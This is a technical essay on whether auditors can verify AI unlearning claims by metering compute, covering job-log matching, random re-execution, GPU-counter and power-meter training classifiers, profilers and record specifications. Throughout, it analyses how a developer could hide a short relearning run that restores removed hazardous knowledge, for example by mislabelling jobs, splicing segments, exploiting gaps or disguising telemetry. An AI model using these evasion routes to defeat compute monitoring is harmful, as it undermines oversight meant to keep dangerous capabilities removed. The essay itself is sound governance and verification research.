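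Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells assessments of this kind and would benefit from stricter standards, but the objection is valid, because two companies could hire auditors with very different access and both meet the commitment.

### Building the list and matching it

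Proposals for verifying AI treaties go much further. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, developers would declare how they used every large cluster. Each declaration would include the model's weights, its training and usage data, its training code, and anything else the checks require, such as intermediate results and chip utilization figures. The auditor would examine all this on secure hardware that releases only the conclusions.

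The registry has to be complete as well as accurate. Baker and colleagues suggest that the chips could help reveal missing jobs. Built-in security features would ensure that a chip runs only approved system software, which would issue a signed certificate for each job and count the certificates. If a chip has issued 1,000 certificates and the developer hands over 999, one job is missing, however small it was. But the count is reliable only if the developer cannot secretly disable the security features, and Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could defeat current versions.

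With ordinary records, the auditor would go through the scheduler's log job by job and look for the declared use that explains each entry. Suppose the auditor does this for one eight-chip server over one day, or 192 GPU-hours:

| Record | Developer's explanation | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 14-hour job | Part of a declared pretraining run | 112 |
| 28-minute job | The declared unlearning run | 3.8 |
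| 28-minute job | Evaluation of the unlearned model | 3.8 |
| 3-hour interactive session | Debugging | 24 |
| No job | Idle, restarting or under repair | 48.4 |

The evaluation, the debugging session and the idle time could each hide a relearning run, even though every hour has an explanation and the total is correct. The debugging and idle time together come to 72.4 GPU-hours, enough for 19 example runs on one server in one day.

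The auditor can test some explanations more easily than others. For the evaluation, the developer can supply the model, the questions and the answers, and the auditor can check that the model gives those answers. This shows that the evaluation took place, but not that it took 28 minutes. Baker and colleagues list several ways to make declared work appear to have used more compute than it did. A developer could claim to have repeated a job that it ran only once, or declare code containing calculations that it never ran. It could also claim that a model produced outputs that the developer had predicted using less compute. They propose looking for duplicate jobs, inspecting the code for useless calculations, and asking the developer to reproduce the model's internal activity as well as its answers. They consider useless calculations the hardest of these to rule out. To hide the example run,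 the developer would need to overstate the compute used by its declared work by only 3.8 GPU-hours.

Debugging is even harder to verify, because it may leave nothing that anyone could reproduce. Idle time produces no output, so the auditor has to rely on telemetry and maintenance records.

When an explanation remains doubtful, Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor ask for clarification, then investigate the case, then apply more intrusive checks to a small part of the cluster. Temporary shutdowns and partial penalties would follow. These steps suit an agreement under which doubtful cases are rare and large, but an auditor looking for a half-hour run would have to raise questions about almost every server almost every day.

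### How much is left over

Training released models takes up a minority of a developer's research computing. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated this share at three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They define a final training run as all the training that went into a particular released model, including the stages after pretraining.

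| Company | Period of spending | Research compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Year to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Year to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the money went to experiments at various scales, generating training data, basic research, and models the companies never released. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the final runs' share by converting the compute behind each released model into dollars, using assumed ranges for utilization and chip prices.

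These estimates are rough. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's final training compute, and its cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family of models, the share of MiniMax's spending that went to final runs falls to 12.2%, with a 90% confidence interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. Still, final runs are a minority of the spending at all three companies, and that pattern does not depend on the exact figures.

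The shares also measure spending, not FLOP. Denain and Wu point out that research tends to use chips less efficiently, because it involves more waiting, failed jobs and debugging. If OpenAI's research ran at half the utilization of its final runs, the final runs would be 9.6% of the spending but about 17.5% of the FLOP. Spending is the more relevant measure for reconciliation in GPU-hours, because spending and GPU-hours both include idle time.

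If the example cluster did only research, and the developer declared only the runs that led to released models, those runs would account for 21 to 49 million GPU-hours at these shares. The remaining 167 to 195 million GPU-hours would be enough for 44 to 51 million example runs.

A stricter auditor could require the developer to declare its experiments too. Even if the developer documented 99% of the remaining hours, at least 1.7 million GPU-hours would be unexplained, enough for about 440,000 of the example runs. Documented experiments could also�produce a model with the removed knowledge restored, because unlearning researchers have good reasons to restore it, as Ataee and Triantafillou did to test their own models. The job would be legitimate and declared, but the auditor would still have to find out what happened to that model.

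### Re-running declared work

Matching shows that a record and a declaration are consistent. To check whether the declared work happened, the auditor can repeat some of it. The developer saves checkpoints (copies of the weights and other training state) at intervals during the run. The auditor picks a random pair of neighbouring checkpoints, trains from the earlier one with the declared data and code, and checks whether the result is close enough to the later one. This is the basis of proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* added that the chips could securely log values during training, which the auditor's repeat would have to reproduce.

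Baker and colleagues divide the problem into two requirements. The declared steps must produce the declared result, and there must be no practical way to create such a record without doing the training. Repeating segments tests only the first requirement. For example, a dishonest developer might submit "training" code that overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data. The auditor could repeat the steps and get the declared result even though no training had taken place.

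To rule out forgeries of this kind, Baker and colleagues collect a long list of extra conditions, several of them from work by Choi and colleagues in 2023. They suit an unlearning run unevenly:

- The starting weights should be verifiably random. An unlearning run starts from a trained model, so the auditor would instead have to trace those weights back to a declared pretraining run.
- The model should have memorized the data it saw most recently. After gradient ascent, the auditor should expect the opposite on the forget set.
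- The code should have the structure of ordinary training, with a loss, a gradient and a weight update. Most unlearning methods fit this, but pruning does not.
- Compute accounting should leave the developer too little spare compute to construct a forgery. For a run of 3.8 GPU-hours on the example cluster, this condition is useless, because the developer could spend thousands of times as much on the forgery without affecting the balance noticeably.

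A small run is also easy to check. One eight-chip server can repeat the whole example run in about half an hour, so the auditor doesn't need to sample parts of it. Scher and Thiergart say it would be hard to build computing facilities that rival states would both trust with their models, but an auditor checking only an unlearning run would need a single secure server.

The developer also has little reason to forge a run that it could carry out for about $11. A more likely deception is to do the run late, perhaps the night before the audit, on a copy of the model that nobody uses. Baker and colleagues suggest ways to establish when work took place. The auditor could supply a value that the developer must build into the run, which would prove that the run finished after the auditor sent the value. The developer could also be required to submit intermediate results during the run, which would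 prove that those results existed when it submitted them.

The comparison has to allow for small differences between machines. Baker and colleagues report that, in some experiments, this random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating. The auditor can control some of this variation by using the same type of chip.

Repeating segments is less reliable when the developer joins records from different runs. Suppose a developer finishes its unlearning run, secretly trains the model to relearn the knowledge, and then starts a declared two-week fine-tune, presenting the relearning as one of the fine-tune's segments. With a checkpoint every half hour, the fine-tune has 672 segments, and only the false one would fail when repeated. An auditor who repeated a random tenth of them would have a 10% chance of picking it. Baker and colleagues recommend testing every segment in ways that take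 little compute, such as looking for abrupt jumps in the weights, but a brief LoRA run might not cause a jump large enough to notice.

### How many checks it takes

Random checks can also look for undeclared runs. Divide the cluster's time into N equal units, of which k belong to a hidden run. If the auditor checks a random fraction q of all the units, the chance of including at least one from the hidden run is

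detection probability = 1 − (1 − q)^k

Each unit of the hidden run has a chance of 1 − q of escaping, and the run escapes only if all k units do. Setting the probability to 95% and solving for q gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k) ≈ 3/k, when k is large

The total number of checks is then q × N. If the unit is one GPU-minute, the example cluster has 216 million × 60, or about 13 billion units.

| Hidden run | GPU-minutes in the run (k) | Share to check (q) | Number of checks |
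|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000-token relearning, 70 billion parameters | 5 | 45% | 5.8 billion |
| The example run | 228 | 1.3% | 170 million |
| A thousand full fine-tunes, one trillion parameters | 4.9 million | 0.00006% | 8,000 |
| Pretraining, 70 billion parameters (estimate) | 35 million | 0.000008% | 1,100 |
| A run of a million GPU-hours | 60 million | 0.000005% | 650 |
| Pretraining, Beam | 192 million | 0.000002% | 200 |

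The method works very well for large runs. With 650 checks, the auditor can find a run of a million GPU-hours, whereas a compute balance with a 1% error would reliably reveal only runs of 7.1 million GPU-hours or more. A large run occupies so much of the cluster that a few hundred random minutes are likely to include at least one from that run, so the auditor does not have to measure the whole cluster precisely.

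The example run is so short that the checks can miss it. Finding it takes about 260,000 times as many checks as finding the run of a million GPU-hours. If each check repeats one GPU-minute of work, 170 million checks would take 2.8 million GPU-hours, almost as much as Beam's pretraining, and would occupy about 1,300 chips for the full 90 days.

The share of the cluster's work that the auditor must check depends only on the length of the hidden run, so it stays at 1.3% for a cluster of any size, although the number of checks grows with the cluster. A developer can raise the share by shortening the run. With the relearning recipe in the table, the auditor would have to check nearly half of the cluster's work.

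These figures assume that the auditor always recognizes the hidden run when checking it. If the auditor recognized it only half the time, and each failure were independent, finding the example run would take about twice as many checks. Failures are unlikely to be independent, because a false description that deceives the auditor once will probably do so every time. If one check in a million raised a false alarm, the 170 million checks in each audit period would produce about 170 false alarms.

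An auditor can reduce this work by checking only the jobs where small runs are likely to be. On SAKURAONE, jobs that each ran on a single eight-chip server used 1.8% of GPU time. If the same held for the example cluster, an auditor who checked only those jobs would need about three million checks, or 51,000 GPU-hours of repeated work. That is expensive but feasible for a large audit. The saving disappears if the developer knows about the policy and puts its relearning run inside a larger job or spreads it over several servers.

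Sampling whole jobs would be worse. If the relearning run is one job on the list, k is 1, and a 95% chance of finding it requires checking 95% of the jobs. At the rates in Acme's two clusters, that would be between 380,000 and 13 million jobs in 90 days. The auditor would do better to run a test that takes little compute on every job and re-execute only the suspicious ones, if such a test exists.

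### Confirming one run and excluding another

The auditor can confirm that a declared unlearning run produces the declared weights by repeating 3.8 GPU-hours of work. But the auditor has to repeat 2.8 million GPU-hours, about 740,000 times as much, to be 95% sure that the developer did not also do a relearning run of the same size.

A developer can support the claim that it ran a particular training job on a model by handing over all the evidence for that one event. To show that it did no further training on the model, it would have to account for everything else its chips did. Even an honest developer can only offer more and more records of other work, and any gap in them could hide another run.

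Re-execution therefore cannot make up for a weak search for undeclared runs. Baker and colleagues observe that a dishonest developer will evade whichever check is easier to evade. They also note that verification is simpler if the auditor only has to confirm a positive claim about how the developer used its compute.

An auditor could reasonably certify that the developer applied this unlearning run to this model and obtained these weights. But readers may take this narrow claim to mean that the developer no longer has a model with the knowledge. Desai warns that customers may similarly read the limited findings of AI assessments in general as a broader endorsement, and recommends that every report state what the assessor excluded. For an unlearning claim, the exclusions should include any training after the declared run, unless the auditor has checked for it in another way. Comparing the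 declared weights with those in use is one such check, though it covers only the copies that the auditor can examine.

A finding that no relearning run has taken place applies only up to the end of the audit period, unlike confirmation of an unlearning run, which remains true. The developer could wait until the next day and restore the knowledge in half an hour.

To detect large violations, the auditor can also question staff. Baker and colleagues propose interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers, and point out that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might report a violation. They doubt this would work for small-scale use of a frontier model, because so few people need to take part. One engineer with access to the weights and a server could carry out the example run alone.

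## Recognizing training from GPU counters and power draw

An auditor with millions of log entries needs a test that takes little compute and works on every job. Workload classification comes closest. It uses telemetry to infer whether a chip is training a model, running one or doing something else. It can recognize training in a run as small as the example run because it depends on the chip's behavior from second to second rather than its total work. It could expose a relearning run that a developer had labelled an evaluation, but permitted fine-tunes and declared unlearning runs produce the same signals as relearning.

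### Why training looks different

A chip that runs a language model performs only forward passes, in which it puts text through the model's layers to predict the next token. It processes the prompt all at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. It then generates the answer one token at a time and spends much of that time fetching weights from memory. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and an optimizer update, which applies the changes.

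Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded these phases by clamping a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training. It moves a lot of data but does little arithmetic, so the chip's power draw dips briefly at the end of each step. With LoRA the dip is shorter, because the update changes far fewer weights.

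Training normally takes six FLOP per parameter per token, four of them in the backward pass. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) conclude that training uses about three times as much energy per token as running the model, and that a developer cannot avoid this without giving up the training. However, a monitor cannot measure energy per token directly, because the chip's counters do not count tokens. LoRA also reduces the ratio from three to two.

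Full fine-tuning also needs about eight times as much memory as the weights alone, because it stores optimizer state alongside them. Training must also store the results of each forward pass until the backward pass has used them. LoRA narrows this gap too, because frozen weights need no optimizer state.

During training, a chip's power draw rises and falls in a repeating cycle, because each step usually processes about the same amount of text and ends with a weight update. A chip that serves users draws power less regularly, because requests arrive at irregular times and the software keeps changing which ones it processes together.

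The rhythm matters because a single snapshot can mislead. Rahman and Tajdari measured the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic for 286 non-training set-ups on an H100, and in 101 of them the ratio fell within the range typical of training. Reading a prompt was especially hard to distinguish from training. This matters to auditors because evaluations are among the most common small jobs on a cluster, and a multiple-choice evaluation can consist almost entirely of reading prompts.

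### Classifying jobs from built-in counters

Rahman and Tajdari used nine counters available on every recent Nvidia GPU. The counters measure the chip's utilization, memory activity, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction between the chip and the rest of the server. Reading them once a second does not noticeably slow the job.

The data come from 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of these runs, 867 trained a model and 352 ran a finished one. The other 185 included physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips.

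They divided each recording into short windows and calculated 166 statistics for each one, such as averages, trends and the strength of any repeating pattern. A random forest, in this case a set of 400 decision trees that vote on the answer, then decided whether the chip was training. On runs that it had not seen before, with 30-second windows, the classifier had:

- an accuracy of 98.2%, the share of all windows that it classified correctly
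- a recall of 98.9%, the share of training windows that it recognized as training
- a false-positive rate of 3.06%, the share of other windows that it mistook for training

Five-second windows were nearly as accurate, at 98.15%. The fastest LoRA benchmark takes 24 seconds, which is long enough for four full windows. The classifier also stayed above 99% accuracy on unfamiliar hardware when Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth.

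Only 42 of the 1,404 runs were ordinary LoRA fine-tunes, which is about 5% of the runs that involved training. A classifier could do badly on such a small group and still have a high average, but its recall limits how badly. The classifier missed 1.1% of all training windows, so if LoRA runs supplied 5% of those windows, it missed at most 22% of the LoRA windows.

Gargiulo and Kulp offer stronger evidence on LoRA. Their 930 five-second recordings include 170 of LoRA fine-tuning, covering 17 open models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters. Their classifier separated training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. For inference, they recorded only the reading of prompts, the part that most resembles training.

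These results apply to developers who do not try to hide their training. When Rahman and Tajdari disguised it, detection fell to 43–87% on the hardest workloads.

Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they tested no more than eight chips at a time, which leaves open how well the method works on frontier training. This hardly matters for a relearning run, because the example run uses eight chips and a 70-billion-parameter model, and their tests went up to that size. A more serious gap is the range of innocent work they tested, which left out, for example, systems that serve many users at once and large data-processing jobs. A real cluster could have many of both.

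The counter readings also have to be genuine. A cloud company can read the counters on its own machines, but a developer that operates its own cluster controls the software that reports them. Rahman and Tajdari say an auditor would then need a way of reading the counters that the developer cannot alter, a signed channel for the readings, and proof that the monitoring software is the approved version. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores measurements of timing and memory use that might still be informative when the auditor can trust neither the server nor the chip.

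### How many jobs the classifier would flag

The false-positive rate of 3.06% applies to a 30-second window, and a job usually contains many windows. A job as long as the example run has 56 full ones. If errors were independent, an innocent job of that length would have an 82% chance of at least one false flag:

1 − (1 − 0.0306)⁵⁶ ≈ 0.82

The classifier's errors probably are not independent, because a job that resembles training in one window is likely to resemble it in the next. If they were independent, an auditor could deal with them by acting only when, say, half of a job's windows look like training. At the other extreme, all the errors fall on a few jobs that look like training from start to finish, and the classifier would flag about 3% of innocent jobs however the auditor combined the windows.

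Suppose a cluster's log contains 10,000 non-training jobs, 1,000 permitted training jobs and one undeclared relearning run, and that the window rates apply to whole jobs.

| Type of job | Number | Flagged as training |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and other work without training | 10,000 | 306 |
| Permitted training | 1,000 | 989 |
| Undeclared relearning run | 1 | 1 (98.9% likely) |

The auditor would have about 1,296 flagged jobs, only one of which is the relearning run, so a flagged job picked at random has a less than 0.1% chance of being that run. A better classifier could eliminate the 306 false flags, but it would still flag the 1,000 permitted jobs because they are also training.

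A large cluster produces more false flags and more correct ones. If the example cluster logged 400,000 jobs in the same proportions as Acme's Kalos cluster, evaluations alone would produce about 11,400 false flags, and pretraining would produce nearly 13,000 correct ones.

The classifier would still save the auditor a lot of work. If each falsely flagged evaluation were as large as the example run, repeating all 11,400 would take about 43,000 GPU-hours. That is 0.02% of the example cluster's compute, and about 1/65 of what the auditor would need to find the example run by random checks. The classifier saves this work only if the developer labelled the relearning run as something other than training, because a flag on a run listed as a permitted fine-tune would only confirm the label.

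The classifier can also help check a declared unlearning run. If the developer reserved eight chips for half an hour and left them idle, the counters would show no training during the supposed run. Removal by pruning would not look like training either.

### Power meters for a whole site

A power meter outside the chip avoids the problem of forged counters because the auditor can own it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied what such a meter could detect if placed where electricity enters a site.

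The method looks for the repeating power pattern of a large training run. In each step, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange their results. Power drops by around 30% during the exchange, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Training therefore produces a narrow peak in a chart of how strongly the power varies at each frequency. The peak drifts as chips slow down or speed up, so the method divides the recording into overlapping 16-second frames and finds the best continuous path through them. It reports training if the peak along that path stands out clearly enough from everything else.

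Kimpson and colleagues tested this on simulated data because they had no recordings from a real site. With a false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute window, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, even when the rhythm drifted a lot. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, with each reading averaged over no more than half a second. An ordinary meter that reports once a minute would miss the cycle.

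The main run in these tests used 90% of the site's computing power. Kimpson and colleagues also tried smaller shares, and the method still detected every run at 20%, the smallest they tested. On a site that draws 100 MW for computing, a 20% share is 20 MW. Eight H100s at 700 watts each draw 5.6 kW, about 1/3,600 as much.

The simulation also treats small training runs as background. Every simulated site, with or without a large training run, had four smaller training runs and four fine-tunes running at the same time, each using 1.25% of the load. Kimpson and colleagues counted it as correct when the method ignored these fine-tunes. On the 100 MW site, each fine-tune would draw 1.25 MW, as much as 220 copies of the example run.

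Recognizing training from a site-level meter depends on how much the job's power draw changes during each step, and a small job's may change very little. Kimpson and colleagues found that the power draw of a single A100 varied by only about 0.4% during each step, because one chip has no others to exchange results with.

| Change in power during each step | Eight H100s | Share of a 100 MW site |
|---|---|---|
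| 30%, as in a large run | 1.7 kW | 1 part in 60,000 |
| 0.4%, as on a single chip | 22 W | 1 part in 4.5 million |

The example run probably falls between these two rows, because its eight chips exchange results, but over fast connections inside one server. At either level, the run's power draw would have to stand out against the changing power draw of 100,000 other chips.

The auditor also has more time to observe a large run. A frontier run lasts for weeks, so the auditor can accumulate evidence from thousands of five-minute windows. The example run fills fewer than six windows, and a 33-second relearning run is only about twice as long as one of the method's frames.

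Adding up the site's energy use would be even less informative than looking for a rhythm. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements from A100s to calculate how much hidden computation a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 116% of what the chips could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because chips work faster in some formats than in others. Under the tightest restrictions they considered, which included letting the auditor repeat the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%. That share of the example cluster's capacity would be enough for about eight million example runs.

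### Power meters for a single chip

A meter attached to one chip does not have to pick out a small run from the rest of the site. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a current sensor on the power supply of a single H200 to monitor workloads that all involved one small model with 168 million parameters.

The study's method needs no examples of training. The auditor records the chip's current during every activity the developer has declared, which in this study were reading prompts, generating text and idling. The monitor raises an alarm when the current no longer resembles those recordings. It caught all 188 complete training episodes placed between stretches of declared work, including the shortest, which lasted 5.1 seconds, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

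This is the best evidence so far that an outside meter can detect a run as short as a relearning run. Such a meter would be much harder to use on a research cluster, partly because the cluster has so many chips. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if every chip in the example cluster had that rate, the auditor would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour.

The auditor also needs recordings of every kind of declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. The list of declared work might be short for a server that only answers users' questions. But a research cluster runs new code every day, so the auditor would constantly have to record new kinds of work or tolerate alarms.

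If the developer is allowed to fine-tune, the recordings that define normal work would also have to include fine-tuning, and a relearning run might then no longer look unusual. In Kimpson's test, once full fine-tuning made up 7% of those recordings, the monitor flagged no part of a separate full fine-tuning run. The method is therefore best suited to chips on which the developer has promised to do no training.

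### Which model, and on what data

The counters and meters above provide evidence of whether a chip was training, but not of which model it was training or on what data. Rahman and Tajdari present this as an advantage, because a regulator can monitor a developer's chips without access to the developer's weights, data or code. But an auditor checking an unlearning claim also needs to know which model was trained and on what data.

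Three LoRA fine-tunes of the same 70-billion-parameter model could have the same number of steps and the same amount of text per step but different purposes. One might remove hazardous biology knowledge, another might restore it, and the third might teach the model to write better customer-service emails. The restoring run and the email run can use the same code, so their memory use, power draw and rhythm of GPU activity would be practically identical. The removal run might differ slightly if its method compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, but many unlearning methods would look like ordinary fine-tuning.

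Classifiers can also flag work as training when no model has changed. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five kinds of work that produce no trained model but have a power cycle similar to that of training. One performed complete training steps and then discarded each update. Another calculated how the weights should change but never changed them, and a third answered users' requests that arrived in regular bursts. All of their classifiers labelled each kind as training at least 97% of the time. Researchers often calculate weight changes to study how a model works, so this type of false alarm could be common at an AI company.

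An alarm from the single-chip monitor shows only that the chip did something outside the declared list. Kimpson found that the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time on undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, and that it gave this work scores similar to those for training. After an alarm, the auditor would have to ask the developer for an explanation, as nuclear inspectors do when they find an anomaly.

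### Profiling tools and their overhead

Engineers use profilers to find out why a program is slow. Profilers provide more detail than the nine built-in counters, though some slow the program down considerably.

The least disruptive option is to read the hardware counters described in *Profiling*, part of the documentation for NVIDIA's monitoring software. They measure how busy the chip's matrix-multiplication units and memory are, and how much data passes between chips. They produce a reading once a second by default and at most ten times a second. Each reading is an average over an interval, so it does not identify individual operations.

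These counters can conflict with more detailed profilers. NVIDIA recommends pausing monitoring while such a profiler runs, which leaves blank readings for the whole server. A half-hour gap on a research cluster could therefore have an innocent explanation. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, observed no such conflict with a newer NVIDIA interface, which also allows ten readings a second. An auditor who required that interface would have less reason to accept gaps.

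More detailed tools record each operation separately. *ProfInfer* does this on small devices that run language models and slows them by less than 4%. A similar tool with a 4% overhead on the example cluster would use 8.6 million GPU-hours in 90 days, almost three times as much as Beam's pretraining.

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses detailed counters for each kernel to check the size of the model that a chip is running. Rahman and Tajdari put the overhead at 1,200–5,300%, so a job takes 13 to 54 times as long. The example run would take about 6 to 25 hours instead of 28 minutes.

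| Method | What it measures | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Nine built-in counters | The chip's overall activity, once a second | None noticeable |
| Nvidia's profiling counters | Activity in parts of the chip, up to ten times a second | Low |
| *ProfInfer* | Each operation, on small devices | Under 4% |
| *Wave* | Detailed counters for each kernel | 1,200–5,300% |

*Wave* comes closer than the other methods to identifying the model. Its public code, released by sept-usc, includes tests of whether the method can detect a developer misstating a model's size by 25%. Such a check could reveal that a company was using a smaller model than it promised. But unlearning and relearning normally leave a model's size unchanged, so the original, unlearned and relearned models would all pass.

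An auditor could limit the overhead by rerunning only suspicious jobs under a profiler. Rerunning the example job with a profiler like *Wave*'s would take roughly 50 to 200 GPU-hours. But the auditor would need the job's code, starting weights and training data to rerun it, and these already show what the job was meant to do.

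## How fine the metering would have to be

In the example, the run occupies one of the cluster's 12,500 servers for 28 minutes out of 90 days. To rule out such a run, an auditor would need readings from every chip about once a second, with no unexplained gaps. The auditor would also need a description of every job, recorded so that the developer could not change it afterwards. Storing this data would be cheap, but making it trustworthy is much harder, and nobody has yet demonstrated a complete system that does so.

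### From totals to intervals

As in nuclear accounting, shorter periods make a balance more sensitive. In a single day, the example cluster has 2.4 million GPU-hours available, so a 1% standard error is 24,000 GPU-hours. An auditor who draws up a balance every day has 90 chances of a false alarm per quarter, and would have to raise the alarm level from 1.645 to about 3.25 standard errors to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. The smallest run that the auditor would catch 95% of the time is then

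(3.25 + 1.645) × 24,000 ≈ 118,000 GPU-hours

This is 60 times better than a quarterly balance, but it still leaves room for about 31,000 example runs.

The auditor could also draw up a separate balance for each server every hour, which makes 27 million balances of 8 GPU-hours each. The alarm level rises to 5.9 standard errors, but each standard error is only 0.08 GPU-hours, so the smallest detectable run is about 0.6 GPU-hours, a sixth of the example run. This calculation assumes that errors follow a bell curve even in very rare cases, which is optimistic for real meters.

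In theory, a separate balance for each server in each hour would catch the run. But the auditor needs a declared figure to calculate each balance, so the developer has to specify which job was on every server at all times. Once it has done so, the hours will normally add up, and the auditor has to find out whether the job descriptions are true.

More frequent readings help little without this change of method. If the auditor adds them up into a quarterly total, a 1% error in the estimate of declared work still hides any run smaller than 7.1 million GPU-hours.

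| Metering level | Smallest run the auditor can resolve | What the auditor still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly total for the site | 7.1 million GPU-hours | Whether a smaller remainder is inefficiency or hidden work |
| Daily total for the cluster | 118,000 GPU-hours within one day | The same, and whether a larger run continued over several days |
| Job log | Any run with its own entry | What the job did, and whether another run took place inside it |
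| Record of every GPU-minute | About a minute on one chip | Whether the chip was training a model or running one |
| Record of every GPU-second | About five seconds on one chip | Which model the chip was training, and on what data |
| Record of the computation itself | A single training step | What happened on chips without such records |

The five-second figure comes from Kimpson's single-chip power monitor, which detected training episodes as short as 5.1 seconds. Only a record of the computation itself could distinguish a relearning run from another fine-tune of the same size.

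Cankaya reaches a similar conclusion about treaties between rival states in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Cankaya argues that totals such as a model's training FLOP reveal too little to catch covert development, and instead wants evidence that identifies every forward pass.

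### The specification

An auditor who wanted to see every relearning run would need records that meet five conditions:

- They cover every chip in the metered cluster for the whole audit period.
- They include at least one reading per chip per second, and each reading covers all the time since the previous one.
- They have no gaps that the developer cannot explain with evidence.
- The developer cannot alter them or feed false readings into them.
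- They tie each interval to a job, and the developer has committed to a description of that job's code, data, starting weights and resulting weights.

The shortest useful run determines the interval between readings. Ataee and Triantafillou's relearning recipe would take 33 seconds on eight H100s, or about four seconds if the developer spread it perfectly over 64. One reading per second would then give the auditor about four readings from each chip, so few that a slower rate would be risky.

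An auditor needs records of more than 99.999998% of the cluster's chip time to leave too little unrecorded time for the example run. Ordinary hardware failures could leave far more time than that unrecorded. If each of the 4,320 failures expected in 90 days left a half-hour gap in one server's records, the records would still be 99.992% complete, but the missing 17,280 GPU-hours would be enough for about 4,500 example runs.

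The developer would therefore need to prove that a chip did nothing during a gap. The auditor's own electricity meter could show that a server was off. For chips that stay on, Baker and colleagues suggest a built-in counter that nobody can turn back, which goes up with every clock cycle the chip runs without approved system software.

Cankaya also describes filling a server's memory with random data and then demanding randomly chosen pieces of it at short notice. A server with a full memory has no room for a 140-gigabyte model. Filling the working memory of a few hundred chips takes tens of minutes, about as long as the example run, so this option suits chips that will be idle for hours. The auditor also has to be sure that the answers come from that server and not from another one nearby. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that an auditor can tell the two apart over a network.

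The developer could send the auditor a hash of each record as soon as it exists, so that the auditor could detect later changes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, but the auditor cannot work out the file's contents from the hash. One 32-byte hash per chip per minute would come to about 415 gigabytes per quarter for the example cluster. The hashes would not show that the records were true to begin with.

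The job descriptions need enough detail for the auditor to repeat the work. For running a model, Cankaya lists the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the developer divided the work among chips, and the number of requests in each batch. To repeat training, the auditor would also need the data in the right order and the optimizer's settings and stored state.

The description must include a hash of the resulting weights, even when the developer says it deleted them. Otherwise, the developer could declare a relearning run as a failed experiment and keep the model. With the hash, the auditor can demand the weights and test them for the removed knowledge. If the developer no longer has them, the auditor can recreate them by repeating the run.

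### The cost of the records

Reading Rahman and Tajdari's nine built-in counters once a second on the example cluster would produce

100,000 chips × 7,776,000 seconds × 9 counters ≈ 7 × 10¹² values per quarter

At four bytes per value, that is 28 terabytes. If disks cost $50 per terabyte, the auditor could store everything for $1,400. The cluster's chip time over the same 90 days would cost $648 million at $3 per GPU-hour.

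A log of the computation itself would be larger. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) roughly estimate that a chip runs ten kernels a second and that describing each takes a kilobyte. The example cluster would then produce a gigabyte per second, or 7.8 petabytes per quarter, which would cost about $390,000 to store. Each chip's share would be only 78 gigabytes, but Petrie and Aarne warn that no single device could easily hold or analyse a large cluster's combined log. The chips would have to analyse it in parts.

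Ten kernels a second looks low for some work. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers, so a chip that generates 20 tokens a second with it runs 1,600 layers a second. If every chip did similar work and logged one entry per layer, the quarterly log would grow to 1.2 exabytes and the disks would cost about $62 million. Most of the entries would be nearly identical, though, so compression should make the log far smaller.

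Describing the jobs would be a bigger burden than storing the readings. If an engineer spent five minutes describing each job, the 400,000 jobs expected at the rate of Acme's Kalos cluster would occupy about 67 people full-time for the quarter, and the 14 million expected at Seren's rate would occupy about 2,300. The scheduler would have to write most descriptions automatically, by hashing the code, data and weights when each job started and finished.

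This would work well for jobs with fixed inputs but badly for interactive sessions, in which a researcher may change the code every few minutes. The developer could require researchers to commit each change before running it, or forbid training in such sessions. Either rule would slow down research, and storage estimates don't account for that slowdown.

The descriptions also cover a developer's most valuable secrets. Hashes protect them until the auditor checks a job, but then someone or something has to examine the actual code, data and weights. The readings are also only as trustworthy as the hardware that takes them. Most of the engineering in current proposals is meant to solve these two problems.

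### Recording network traffic

Cankaya's design would add monitoring to chips that developers already own. It treats a few hundred chips as a closed unit and puts taps on the links that carry commands, text and files in and out. The taps copy the passing data but send the auditor only hashes of it. The developer keeps the traffic and a list that matches each part of it to a job.
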